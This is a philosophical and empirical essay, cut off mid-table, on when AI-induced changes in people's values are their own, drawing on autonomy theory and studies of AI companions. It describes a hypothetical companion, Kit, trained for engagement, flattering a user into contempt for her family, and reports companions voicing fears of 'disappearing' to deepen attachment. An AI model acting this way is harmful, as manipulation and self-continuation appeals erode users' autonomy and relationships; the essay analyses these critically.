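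Clara, a chemist with no religion, starts reading about Judaism after a friend's funeral. The first rabbi she approaches turns her away, as rabbis often do by custom. She comes back, studies for three years, keeps a notebook of objections, and converts.

Owen has never cared about wristwatches. His video app shows him a clip of someone repairing one, he watches it to the end, and the app shows him more like it. Eight months later he owns four watches and reads about watch mechanisms on the bus.

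Lena, 23, talks most nights to an AI companion she named Kit. When she complains about her mother, Kit replies that small people resent anyone who outgrows them. Kit's training favoured replies that kept users talking, though nobody at the company wrote that line. After her father's illness, Lena had promised herself never to miss the family's Sunday lunch. After ten months of talking to Kit, she despises her family, no longer goes, and believes she always felt this way. Around one o'clock on Sundays she gets uneasy and talks to Kit until the feeling passes.

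Most people would probably say that Clara's new values are her own and Lena's are not, and would be unsure about Owen's. A good test should explain these reactions or give a reason to revise them.

### Asking the person afterwards

The simplest test is to ask whether the person, having thought it over, endorses the value they now hold. This fits Frankfurt's view that people make a desire their own by identifying with it. Clara endorses her faith and Owen is happy with his hobby. Lena also endorses her contempt for her family, and would say that she finally sees them clearly.

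The test is not enough on its own because the influence may have produced the endorsement along with the value. Kit's replies taught Lena to despise her mother and also to see herself as someone who had outgrown her family, and a person who sees herself that way will approve of the contempt. Lena still feels uneasy on Sundays, so she would fail Frankfurt's later requirement that the endorsement be wholehearted. But a few more months with Kit might remove the unease. She would then pass because the influence had lasted longer, so passing cannot show that the influence was acceptable.

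Asking whether the earlier person would have approved doesn't help either. Lena at 22 would have been horrified by what she now thinks of her mother, but Clara before the funeral might have been just as horrified by keeping the Sabbath. Giving earlier selves a veto could block both changes. Carroll and colleagues ran into the same problem when they scored an assistant by a user's initial or final values.

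Later endorsement is still some evidence that a change is the user's own, especially when circumstances change. Clara's endorsement of her faith would be stronger evidence if it survived her rabbi's moving away and a year of arguments with her brother. If Lena were just as contemptuous after two months without Kit, that would also be some evidence, though weaker if she had spent those months alone.

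Regret is also informative, but only if it concerns the value. If Lena missed the lunch at which her brother announced his engagement, she might be sorry to have missed the news but despise him as much as ever. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to search Claude conversations for distorted value judgments. Its instructions excluded regret over an action merely because it turned out badly, as well as discomfort that came from other people, therapy or a religious community rather than the AI.

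### Looking at how the value arose

Historical tests depend on how someone came to hold a value. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele compares two academics. Ann works very hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but wants a more varied life. Her dean then has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's, and she now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, endorses doing so. Mele concludes that Beth is less autonomous than Ann, even though their present attitudes are alike, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values that she can't shed.

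On Mele's account, Clara's values are her own because she used those capacities in her three years of study. Owen's taste is probably his own too. He didn't choose the clips, but he could lose interest in watches as easily as he once lost interest in sourdough. Lena's case is harder because Kit flattered her and gave her a one-sided picture, yet she kept her ability to think and answered every message herself. Mele's condition suits brainwashing better than ten months of agreeable conversation, and it would count Lena's contempt as not her own only if she could no longer give it up.

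The philosopher John Christman's test covers slower influences. In 1991, he asked whether the person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it as it happened. In a later version, he asked whether they would feel alienated from the value if they reflected on how they came to have it. To be alienated, the person would have to repudiate the value and be unable to fit it into a life story they could accept as theirs, which is more than wishing for a better character.

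If Lena read all ten months of her chats in one weekend, she would see that Kit never asked for her mother's side of anything, and that the remark about small people followed a complaint about a phone call concerning the boiler. She might well feel that the contempt had come from somewhere else, or she might admire Kit's insight. Christman therefore requires that nothing distort the reflection, including whatever produced the value. In theory, this rules out approval that Kit's influence produced, but applying it means working out how Lena would judge the chats if Kit had never affected her judgment, which no one can observe.

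Critics of historical tests point to childhood. Nobody reflected critically on their first language or their parents' religion before acquiring it, and if an uncritical start disqualified a value, hardly any values would count as a person's own. Mele can answer that nobody can bypass capacities a small child doesn't yet have. Christman can answer that most adults who review their upbringing don't repudiate what it gave them. A value can also begin badly and become a person's own later. Suppose an app gets Owen to take an evening class in watch repair. If he finds the work maddening but persists because he has come to admire the skill, the app's role hardly matters any more.

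The history of a change in values also includes the kind of help the person had. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as distortion when an AI helped users articulate values they already held, or when it corrected a factual mistake and their values changed as a result. If Kit had helped Lena work out from bank statements that her brother was stealing from their mother, her lower opinion of him would rest on something he did.

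*A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* proposes a high bar for doubting someone's values. It allows a judgment of inauthenticity only if a person has seriously deviating desires and those desires have alien causes. Few people would meet both conditions, which the article treats as a merit because it opposes paternalism. The caution is reasonable, since a mistaken judgment is itself harmful. For example, a relative who told Clara that her faith was only the rabbi's influence would be dismissing three years of her thought.

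### Steering the change while it happens

Endorsement and history are easiest to judge once a change is over, but Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, proposes a criterion that also applies during it. Her "value change problem" is the task of building AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government gained and holds power, whether or not its laws are good. Ammann likewise judges the process of change rather than the new value, because when a person's values change, so do their standards for judging those values.

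Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how far the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. She gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. One falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Another joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third has no view of jazz until a recommender system fills their screen with videos about it. Ammann considers the listener's change largely legitimate and the cult member's largely illegitimate. The viewer's case has elements of both, since the system may weaken a person's ability to reflect and change course, but far less than a cult does.

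Clara's change is legitimate because she could leave at any point in her three years, and the rabbi's initial refusal made leaving the easiest option. Like the jazz viewer, Owen is in a grey area. He could have closed the app, but he never decided to take up watches, and the app selected each clip to keep him watching.

Lena could have deleted Kit at any time, but she was less able than Clara to steer the change because she didn't know it was happening. She thought she was describing her family, not changing her mind about it. Each month of contempt also made her less likely to want to stop, and once she no longer went to the lunches, she lost the people most likely to contradict Kit. The ability to correct course therefore has to include some awareness that one's values are changing and some access to reasons against the change. By this standard, Lena's change is illegitimate, even though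 she was free to stop.

Some good changes require a person to give up the ability to stop. A man with a drinking problem might enter a clinic and ask the staff to keep his car keys for a month, knowing he will beg for them on the fourth day. He understands the arrangement and has set its limits, so he steers the process as a whole. A harder case is a change that nobody could interrupt but everyone would welcome. Ammann accepts that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made the whole world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved. She would rather lose some good changes than permit a power that could just as easily bring about terrible ones.

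### Blocking a legitimate change

Ammann argues that protecting people's present values from all change would be a mistake, because preventing a legitimate change is also wrong. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, she argues that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to find out whether they are mistaken now. She also argues that people designing a society without knowing their own place in it would want everyone to be free to develop new values.

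Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse to explain how AI might block such changes. Values guide attention, and a precise measure of a value guides it more narrowly. A student who cares about learning and receives grades will start to notice what earns grades. Curiosity doesn't earn grades, so the student has fewer chances to discover that it matters, and grades crowd out the learning they stood for. Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect because it can pursue a fixed measure more effectively than people do and in more areas of life. For example, if an assistant helps someone choose a hobby that matches their recorded values, they are less likely to come to care about something new.

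In a version of each of the three cases, the system wrongs the user by obstructing a change of values. Clara's assistant might have stored "not religious" in the month before the funeral, and then answered her questions about the Sabbath with tips for getting out of family rituals. Once Owen's feed shows only watches, he is less likely to come across the next thing he might love. Kit can wrong Lena both ways. It helped to produce her contempt, and it could answer the first sign of softening with a stored list of old grievances.

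An obstacle is not always an obstruction in this sense. The rabbi who turned Clara away made conversion harder, but he did so openly and she could return. An assistant that raised strong objections to Judaism would have treated her similarly. She would have had much more reason to complain if it had quietly stopped mentioning Judaism.

### Reaching for a value one does not yet grasp

If people must understand a change in order to steer it, even Clara may seem to fail the test. Before she had lived as a Jew, she couldn't fully know what she was working towards, for the reasons L. A. Paul gives about transformative experience. The philosopher Agnes Callard answers this worry in *Aspiration* (2018) with her account of the aspirant, who works to acquire a value they still understand only vaguely.

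One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student wants to love classical music for its own sake but doesn't yet, and may need the prospect of a good grade to get through a symphony. She can't cite the full value of the music as her reason for taking the class, because she doesn't grasp it. The grade alone doesn't explain her choice either, since someone who wanted only the grade would be satisfied with an easier class. Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she will understand only if she succeeds. The student acts on this reason while knowing that her grasp of it is inadequate, and this knowledge keeps her trying to hear more.

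Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value they already grasp. Someone who takes the same class to impress a rich uncle is ambitious. He can learn every composer's dates without changing his values.

Callard also sees the change as work spread over years, whereas Paul concentrates on a choice between two lives. Clara went to a service, found parts of it moving and parts tedious, and read about the tedious parts. Each step gave her a slightly better idea of what she was trying to value, so she didn't have to sit down one evening and compare a secular life with a religious life she couldn't imagine. Under Ammann's criterion, this partial but improving understanding is enough for her to steer the change.

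Proleptic reasons are open to abuse, because a cult can also tell recruits that they will understand everything once they join. The difference is whether a person's doubts can count against the values she is being taught. The music student can notice that she is bored, ask why, and conclude after a year that the music is at fault. Clara could use her notebook to examine her doubts in the same way. A group that treats every objection as proof that the recruit needs more training removes this check.

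Aspiring to a new value is good evidence that it is someone's own, but the absence of aspiration is only weak evidence that it isn't, since people fall in love or grow patient with age without aspiring to. Owen wasn't aspiring when the first clip appeared, but he would be if he took the evening class because he sensed there was more to the craft than he could yet see. Lena wanted comfort after bad phone calls and never tried to become contemptuous, but this alone doesn't condemn her change.

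### What counts as manipulation

One could ask whether anyone manipulated the user into the new value, instead of examining the value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces manipulation with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might then charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes his option seem more fitting than it is.

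On a common definition, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Not every appeal to emotion is manipulative, because emotions are often a correct response to the facts. If Lena's mother had been stealing from her, Kit could have made Lena angry without manipulating her. Irving's last tactic is manipulative because the mood makes his option seem better than it is.

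Definitions of manipulation differ most over what the manipulator must have in mind. *Autonomy by Design*, the paper that began the dispute described below, notes that some accounts stress the manipulator's intentions and others carelessness. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* shows why this matters for software with the example of an algorithm that shows videos about insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, both to people who fantasise about an uprising and to people who fear one. The frightened viewers seem to be victims of manipulation, but the engineer expected the algorithm only to match people with things that already interested them. If manipulation requires an intent to manipulate, it's hard to say who manipulated them.

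*Rethinking Manipulation* avoids this difficulty by defending the indifference view, which holds that manipulators choose a method because it works, not in order to show the other person reasons. This definition covers Kit, since training favoured its replies because they prolonged conversations, whether or not they told Lena anything true about her mother. It also covers Owen's feed. But the definition may cover too much. A baker who props the shop door open so that the smell of bread reaches the street is choosing what works, and few passers-by would say that he had manipulated them.

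Another approach is to identify what manipulation damages. In a 2023 chapter with Shlomo Cohen, the philosopher Ron Aboodi argues that it often disrespects a person's "deliberative project", the continuing effort to run one's life by one's own ideals, plans and commitments. Whether making someone less rational disrespects their autonomy therefore depends on how much being rational matters to their project. Lena's promise about Sunday lunch was part of her project, and Kit's replies worked against it. Owen had no commitments about watches that his feed could disturb, but the case would be different if he had been saving the money for a deposit on a flat.

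### The dispute over unnoticed shifts

Aboodi also takes one side in a dispute about whether a change of values can damage a person's autonomy when no one manipulated them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, study professionals and others who use AI to help them decide. They divide autonomy into competence, the skills needed to decide well, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind a decision are truly the person's own. They accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may still produce better code with an AI. They worry more about people losing control over their values.

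Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a new value fits their practical identity only if they can become aware that their values have shifted. If AI systems pass on values that users can't detect, users can't accept or reject them. Over many interactions, the shifts may add up to values that conflict with what the person most cares about. They call this an inauthentic value shift.

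They support the claim with two experiments. In one, people who sorted medical images with help from a biased AI made more errors than people who worked unaided, and still made more once the AI was gone. In the other, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, leaned toward that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't.

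Buijsman and colleagues consider such changes in values harder to repair than a loss of skill, because the affected person may not detect them and may resist changing back. They see a special risk for people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. Language models tend to reflect American values, so users elsewhere are more likely to absorb values that conflict with their own.

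Aboodi replied later in 2025 with a commentary subtitled *A WEIRD Concern*, arguing that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them but are not a separate problem, and that the concern with inauthenticity and autonomy is itself peculiar to WEIRD cultures. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) answered in *Inauthentic Value Shifts: More than Manipulation*. They maintain that designers must address the problem of people becoming alienated from their identity, and that the American slant of language models makes it a particular concern for other cultures.

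Aboodi's objection about manipulation is right insofar as a shift isn't bad merely because nobody noticed it. People who join a new workplace absorb its attitudes to punctuality or swearing without reflection, and most wouldn't mind if a friend pointed it out. The evidence Buijsman and colleagues cite also doesn't establish their claim. The people who wrote with a biased assistant failed to notice its bias, but that doesn't show they were unable to notice that their own opinions had changed. And the experiments measured errors and an opinion about social media, which are much narrower than values.

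But the objection doesn't show that only manipulation matters. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. On those accounts, no one manipulated Lena, yet she has broken a promise that mattered to her, for reasons she would probably reject after a weekend rereading her own transcripts. According to *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, such cases harm autonomy, which requires that a person's reasons for acting fit their commitments and plans. Social media algorithms prompt people to act on reasons unconnected to either.

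Aboodi's own work on manipulation supports this conclusion. If manipulation is troubling partly because it can hinder a person's deliberative project, an influence that hinders the project without manipulating anybody causes at least that harm, though it may not also be disrespectful. So Aboodi and Buijsman and colleagues can both be fair in their assessments: Aboodi in saying that nobody has wronged Lena in the way Irving would wrong Tonya, and Buijsman and colleagues in saying that something has gone wrong for her and that the developer should fix it.

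Adopting the indifference view avoids much of this disagreement, because Kit is manipulative on that view. Someone who holds that only manipulation is wrong could then condemn most of the cases that worry Buijsman and colleagues. They still couldn't condemn a companion whose replies aimed to show Lena reasons but leaned towards independence through some accident of training.

The cultural objection has some historical support. According to Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, most European moral thought before Kant was about whom people must obey and why, and the modern idea of autonomy as the basis of human dignity began with him. But an idea with a narrow origin can still be right. The objection is stronger against the requirement that people be able to inspect each new value and judge it against who they are. Someone who takes their values from scripture or their elders,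 and sees no merit in personally approving those values, has not obviously failed at anything.

The worry about American values doesn't depend on that requirement. Suppose Lena grew up in a family where caring for parents is a duty that nobody chooses. If Kit's replies weaken her sense of that duty, she has lost something by her family's standards and by those she held a year ago, and both she and her family can object without a concept of authenticity. The idea of practical identity fits this case well, since being a daughter can be a practical identity. There is also limited evidence of a push in this direction. Rahman and colleagues measured a shift towards personal interests and connect it with the WEIRD slant that others have found in language models, though their participants were American and the shift soon faded.

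Some philosophers would keep autonomy but redefine it. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* describes relational autonomy, which emphasises how much relationships and culture shape a person's capacity to govern themselves. This explains why Lena's separation from her family is part of the damage as well as a result of it. But taken too far, the idea would give Clara's parents a say over whether her conversion was really hers. A test that protects both women has to value Lena's ties for what they contribute to her judgment, without letting relatives decide which values she may hold.

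Buijsman and colleagues' claim about inauthentic value shifts therefore holds only in a narrower form. An unnoticed shift matters when it conflicts with commitments the person still has, because they then lose the chance to correct it. But this test fails to detect the most complete changes. Once Lena stops feeling uneasy on Sundays and no longer thinks of herself as a daughter, the contempt no longer conflicts with any of her commitments. How the change came about and how far she could steer it can still count against its being her own.

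### Where the tests agree and disagree

Clara's conversion passes all the tests, but the results for Owen and Lena vary. Owen's result depends mainly on how much it matters that the feed chose the clips to hold his attention, and Lena's on whether a process can be faulty when no one intended the result and she could have left. Someone judging a real case will usually learn most from Christman's and Ammann's tests, because a change can fail them even if the user endorses it and nobody planned it.

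| Test | Clara's conversion | Owen's taste for watches | Lena's contempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | Her own | His own | Her own, apart from the unease on Sundays |
| Mele: no bypassing of her or his capacities | Her own | Probably his own | Probably her own, unless she can no longer shed it |
| Christman: no alienation after reviewing the history | Her own | Probably his own | Probably not her own, if she could reflect without Kit's influence |
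| Ammann: able to steer and correct the change | Legitimate | Unclear | Illegitimate, because she didn't know it was happening |
| Callard: reaching for a value not yet grasped | Aspiration | Not at first, though a class could make it so | Not aspiration, which settles little |
| Manipulation that requires intent | None | None | None |
| Manipulation as indifference to reasons | None | Present | Present |
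| Inauthentic value shift | None | None, unless it conflicts with his commitments | Present while she still cares about her promise |

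## How AI influence differs from that of friends, teachers and advertisers

Suppose Ruth had confided in a friend, Dawn, instead of an AI assistant. Dawn left the same school two years earlier to write textbooks, and she remembers every complaint Ruth makes about the head teacher. Dawn tells her she was always too independent for a staff room. Ruth starts to say so herself, and in September she resigns. Most people would see this as an ordinary friendship with a slightly pushy friend.

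A sceptic can use Dawn to argue that AI raises no new concern. People have always learned who they are from others. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger notes that someone whose jokes get laughs may come to think of themselves as funny, and that someone whom others call stubborn may come to believe it. Teachers set out to change their students, and advertisers try to create desires. Fears about new technology are also old. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) recalls Plato's story of King Thamus, who objected that writing would make people dependent on it. Almost nobody now sees writing as a threat to being human.

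To answer the sceptic, one has to identify a feature of the assistant's influence that Dawn's, a teacher's or an advertiser's lacks, and show that this feature matters.

### Availability and memory

AI assistants are available at times when friends are not. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who used AI companions or general chatbots for companionship, and several valued having something to talk to when they couldn't call a friend. One described waking at night unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack. Another used a companion to discuss worries that were too repetitive to bring to friends. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports similar views among heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, who listed constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance among the attractions.

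A live-in partner is nearly always available, but an AI assistant is available even more often, and this difference of degree can matter. If Ruth comes home angry from the inspection and her partner, Dawn, is asleep, Ruth's anger has a night to cool before anyone responds to it. An assistant can respond every time she is angry, while the anger is strongest.

Friendships tend to fade when people move or change jobs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that AI companions' lack of such a natural endpoint could be harmful, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Some users do stop on their own. One of Eom and Renner's participants used a chatbot daily for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted the chat after realising that they could now do this alone.

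Memory is harder to compare. An assistant may have an exact record of what Ruth typed in March, which Dawn has long forgotten. But Dawn has seen Ruth teach, has heard her talk about her pupils at the pub, and can ask Ruth's husband how she is. Leuenberger points out that an AI companion has access only to what the user chooses to share, which makes it poorly suited to correcting self-deception. Connecting the assistant to Ruth's calendar and messages would add evidence, but wouldn't show it how she looks at school.

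### Agreement from something that needs nothing

Leuenberger's journal article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026) weighs the benefits of AI companions for a person's view of themselves against the harms. The benefits come largely from features that no friend has.

Conversations with an AI companion can be entirely about the user, since the companion has no life of its own to discuss. Like keeping a diary, this can prompt people to examine themselves. They can tell the companion things that embarrass them, traumatic things that a friend would find hard to hear, or the same dull complaint repeatedly. Putting these into words may help them notice an inconsistency or something they had been hiding from themselves. The companion's agreeable replies can also give them a more confident and positive view of themselves.

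AI companions also let people explore identities without being judged. A user can try out an idealised version of themselves, a different persona or a side they would be uncomfortable showing to others. They can also act out something immoral without harming anyone. Leuenberger thinks this can let people express parts of themselves that would otherwise stay suppressed. For example, someone who has never told anybody that he is gay might say it first to a companion.

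Several AI companion users whom Eom and Renner interviewed described changes in themselves. One had become more confident and wanted human company more since opening up to an AI, but couldn't say whether the cause was its constant affirmation or the problems they had worked through with it. Another said the conversations had sharpened their views on identity and ethics. An autistic participant felt able to be fully themselves because the chatbot didn't judge them for oversharing. All the participants came from Reddit forums about AI companions, so the study probably included few people who had tried one and disliked it. Users' explanations of their own changes are also weaker evidence of an AI's influence than a comparison with similar people who had no companion.

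If a user is cruel to an AI companion, it may not get angry or reject them as a person would, so the user may conclude that the behaviour is tolerable. A companion also requires no empathy, and Leuenberger worries that people who get used to this will show less empathy in their human relationships. Relationships gain some of their value from commitment, vulnerability and overcoming difficulties, as does the part of a person's identity that depends on those relationships.

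Korsgaard holds that practical identities carry obligations. When Dawn's father is dying, for example, her friend Ruth will have to drive over on a school night, and doing so is part of what makes her Dawn's friend. Schiller and colleagues add that people come to understand themselves partly by being visible to someone else, even when this causes shame. An AI system that responds from within the user's own perspective cannot see them from outside as another person can.

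Agreeableness existed long before AI, and developers can adjust how agreeable their systems are. Leuenberger recommends letting users set the level. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 13 people in relationships with AI companions, a survey of 43 people and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Some participants considered the day their companion "called out" their behaviour a milestone.

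Designers cannot so easily give an AI companion needs. A therapist also focuses on the client, but can be hurt and has a life outside the sessions. A company could make its companion seem needy, and some companions already seem so. Lee and colleagues heard of companions that voiced fears of "disappearing" and asked for documents recording the relationship, and such expressions often strengthened users' attachment. If Leuenberger is right that these systems have no needs, the user then feels obliged to help something that cannot benefit from help, which is worse than facing no demands at all.

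The effect of a conversation also depends on whether people believe their partner is human. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did in such conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. So the quality of the replies doesn't fully explain the gap between a person and an assistant.

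### Disclosure and well-being

Telling secrets to an AI companion might do less good than telling a friend, if it matters that the companion cannot confide in return. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, provides the best-known evidence on this. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats totaling 464,687 messages.

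Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main purpose for using a chatbot, though 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on average. Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who did so mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users.

Among people who used chatbots mainly for other purposes, well-being rose slightly with willingness to disclose, with a slope of 0.08. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, well-being fell as willingness to disclose increased, with a slope of 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30. Stanford University (2026) called this negative association especially striking because disclosure tends to go with higher well-being in human relationships. It reported that Zhang and Zhao suspect several causes, including a chatbot's inability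 to share personal information in return.

The result depends on how the researchers identified companionship. When they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main purpose, the difference between the slopes shrank to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

The survey also took place at one point in time, so unhappiness may have led to the disclosure. This is plausible because, among the donated chats with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People with suicidal thoughts will report low well-being whether they confide in a chatbot, another person or nobody. A bereavement, for example, could also cause both the unhappiness and the confiding. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot establish causality.

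Following people over time helps establish whether AI companionship came before changes in well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the researchers did not assign anyone to have a companion, so the link may not be causal. They also corrected statistically for the 63% of participants who dropped out, but this cannot rule out every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

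Experiments give firmer evidence of cause than surveys, but mostly over short periods. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several. In one set, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting daily with a companion relieved loneliness less than texting with a fellow participant, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The experiments and the surveys don't contradict each other, because a companion could easily comfort someone tonight and leave them with fewer friends next year. If Ruth lost Dawn's company, she would also lose Dawn's opinion.

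### Predicting a desire before it forms

A close friend can often guess what a person wants. Schiller and colleagues are concerned about systems that guess first and then act on the guess, which they call interception. An AI tool can produce a draft before the writer has worked out what to say. An assistant with access to someone's messages and calendar can take the steps that the person would otherwise take to fulfil a wish. An AI companion can go further and elicit desires that the person would not have developed through their own relationships.

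An assistant can correctly predict a user's choice and still interfere with it. Suppose a colleague invites Ruth to his leaving party, and her assistant, which has drafted refusals to such invitations before, drafts another. She would probably have refused anyway. But while deciding, she might have remembered that he covered her lessons when her mother fell, and then she might have gone. With the refusal ready on her screen, she sends it and skips the few minutes of thought in which she could have come to want something else.

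Schiller and colleagues suggest that AI systems might keep people's preferences fixed, since people with stable preferences are easier to predict, or might exploit the fact that preferences can change to keep people engaged. They also use Frankfurt's idea of identification to ask whether someone who accepts a machine's accurate plan fully owns the resulting action.

Public relations has tried to shape desires for decades. AI arguably differs in how closely it can personalise its messages and in removing the human labour that once limited how fast anyone could analyse an audience and write for it. An advertising agency writes a campaign and waits for the sales figures, whereas an AI companion can adjust each reply to what the person has just said.

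They argue philosophically and don't measure how often AI predicts a desire before the person has formed it. People also do this to each other, as when a husband tells a waiter what his wife will have. AI differs from people here in degree, and much of the difference depends on whether the product acts before anyone has asked. An assistant could wait for Ruth to say whether she wanted to go to the party and still save her the typing.

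### A company in the relationship

No third party decides how one friend treats another. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that this difference between friends and AI companions has been neglected. A relationship with an AI companion involves the user, the AI system and the company that runs it. The company can rewrite how the companion behaves, but the user cannot hold the company to account from within the relationship.

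According to Lange, the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions:

- independence: what each party contributes comes from that party, and not from an outsider's specification
- non-control: no outsider can decide at will how either party treats the other
- non-substitutability: no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues

Human relationships that seem to break these conditions usually meet them. A café manager sets a barista's hours and menu, but her manner with regular customers is her own. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else, and the child will notice. An advice column may be the closest human case, because a newspaper can give it to a new writer under the old name while readers keep writing in. Even then, the newspaper can't change the writer's character,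 and few readers write in daily.

Lange also compares the provider to a financial firm that scripts every friendly call its advisers make. Because the firm has deliberately led clients to rely on it, it has an obligation to them that a disclaimer in the contract doesn't remove. Lange concludes that there is a strong, though not decisive, moral reason against designing companions that invite the trust of a personal relationship while the provider keeps this power.

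Many users would reply that they know all this. In *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026), Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband called Jack, says that most people like her know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Lange answers with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, or reach Cyrano by talking to Christian. Kay hasn't been fooled, but knowing what she is getting into doesn't let her stop an update to Jack.

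Chatbot updates have shown how much users can have at stake. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika's owner removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed such loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

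Given the timing, the updates probably caused the reaction; a single survey could not establish this. But the figures count posts, and upset people may have posted more than contented ones. Some users in Lee and colleagues' study welcomed GPT-5, including one who said their companion was no longer "mindlessly sycophantic".

A company that controls an AI companion also has indirect power over the people the companion influences. Lee and colleagues' survey respondents ranked the AI company third among influences on their relationship, just behind themselves and the companion and ahead of their friends and family. One interviewee said a companion played a part in their decision to leave a religion. If a provider changed how such a companion discussed faith, it could indirectly affect similar decisions by other users.

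This power comes from the business arrangement, not from AI itself. Lange accepts that a companion would give no outsider this power if it ran on the user's own computer and the user controlled its character.

### One system and millions of users

A person might influence six close friends, whereas a popular AI assistant talks to tens or hundreds of millions of people. Even if the assistant changes each user too slightly for them to notice, the combined effect can change a society.

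Suppose that the priority people give to independence follows a bell curve among 100 million users. Mark a threshold one standard deviation above the average, and imagine that people above it would move abroad for a job even if a parent needed care. If an assistant shifts everybody upward by the same amount, measured in standard deviations, then:

share above the threshold = 1 − Φ(1 − shift)

Here, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A shift of 0.1 raises the share of users above the threshold from 15.9% to 18.4%, or about 2.5 million more people. The proportional effect is larger at the extremes. The share above two standard deviations rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, which is only 600,000 more people but an increase of about a quarter.

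Ordinary experiments are too small to reliably detect a shift of this size. A researcher would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment on value priorities that found a brief shift toward personal interests had 50.

Friends collectively influence as many people, and often more strongly. But while Dawn persuades Ruth to leave, another friend persuades someone else to stay. If friends push in unrelated directions, many people cross the threshold in each direction and the average hardly moves. A single assistant with a consistent slant pushes everyone the same way, so its effects add up. In the example, the share of people more than one standard deviation below the average would fall from 15.9% to 13.6%.

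Like national curricula and advertising campaigns, an AI assistant can push millions of people in one direction. Parents can read a curriculum and argue about it at a school meeting, and everyone on a bus can see the same advertisement, but each of an assistant's users sees only their own conversations, where a slight slant looks like a reply to something they said. However, a developer that finds the slant can correct it for every user at once, which nobody could do with the influence of a million separate friends.

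The calculation assumes that the shift is the same for everyone and lasts. The experiment on value priorities gives some evidence that people shift in a common direction, but not that the effect lasts. The 0.1 figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured a lasting shift of that size across an assistant's users.

If everyone shifts in the same direction by the same amount, they remain as far apart as before, whereas participants in the experiment on self-concept became slightly more alike. Schiller and colleagues expect people's work to become somewhat more alike too, because AI output tends toward an average that rarely reflects a particular user's background.

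The effects may reach people who never use AI. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with language models spread through contact between people. This would weaken one of the protections friends provide. If Dawn had asked the same assistant about her own career, Ruth could hear its slant again from Dawn and mistake it for an independent opinion.

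### Differences of kind, degree and design

| Feature of AI influence | Nearest human counterpart | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | A live-in partner | In degree, and a product can limit it |
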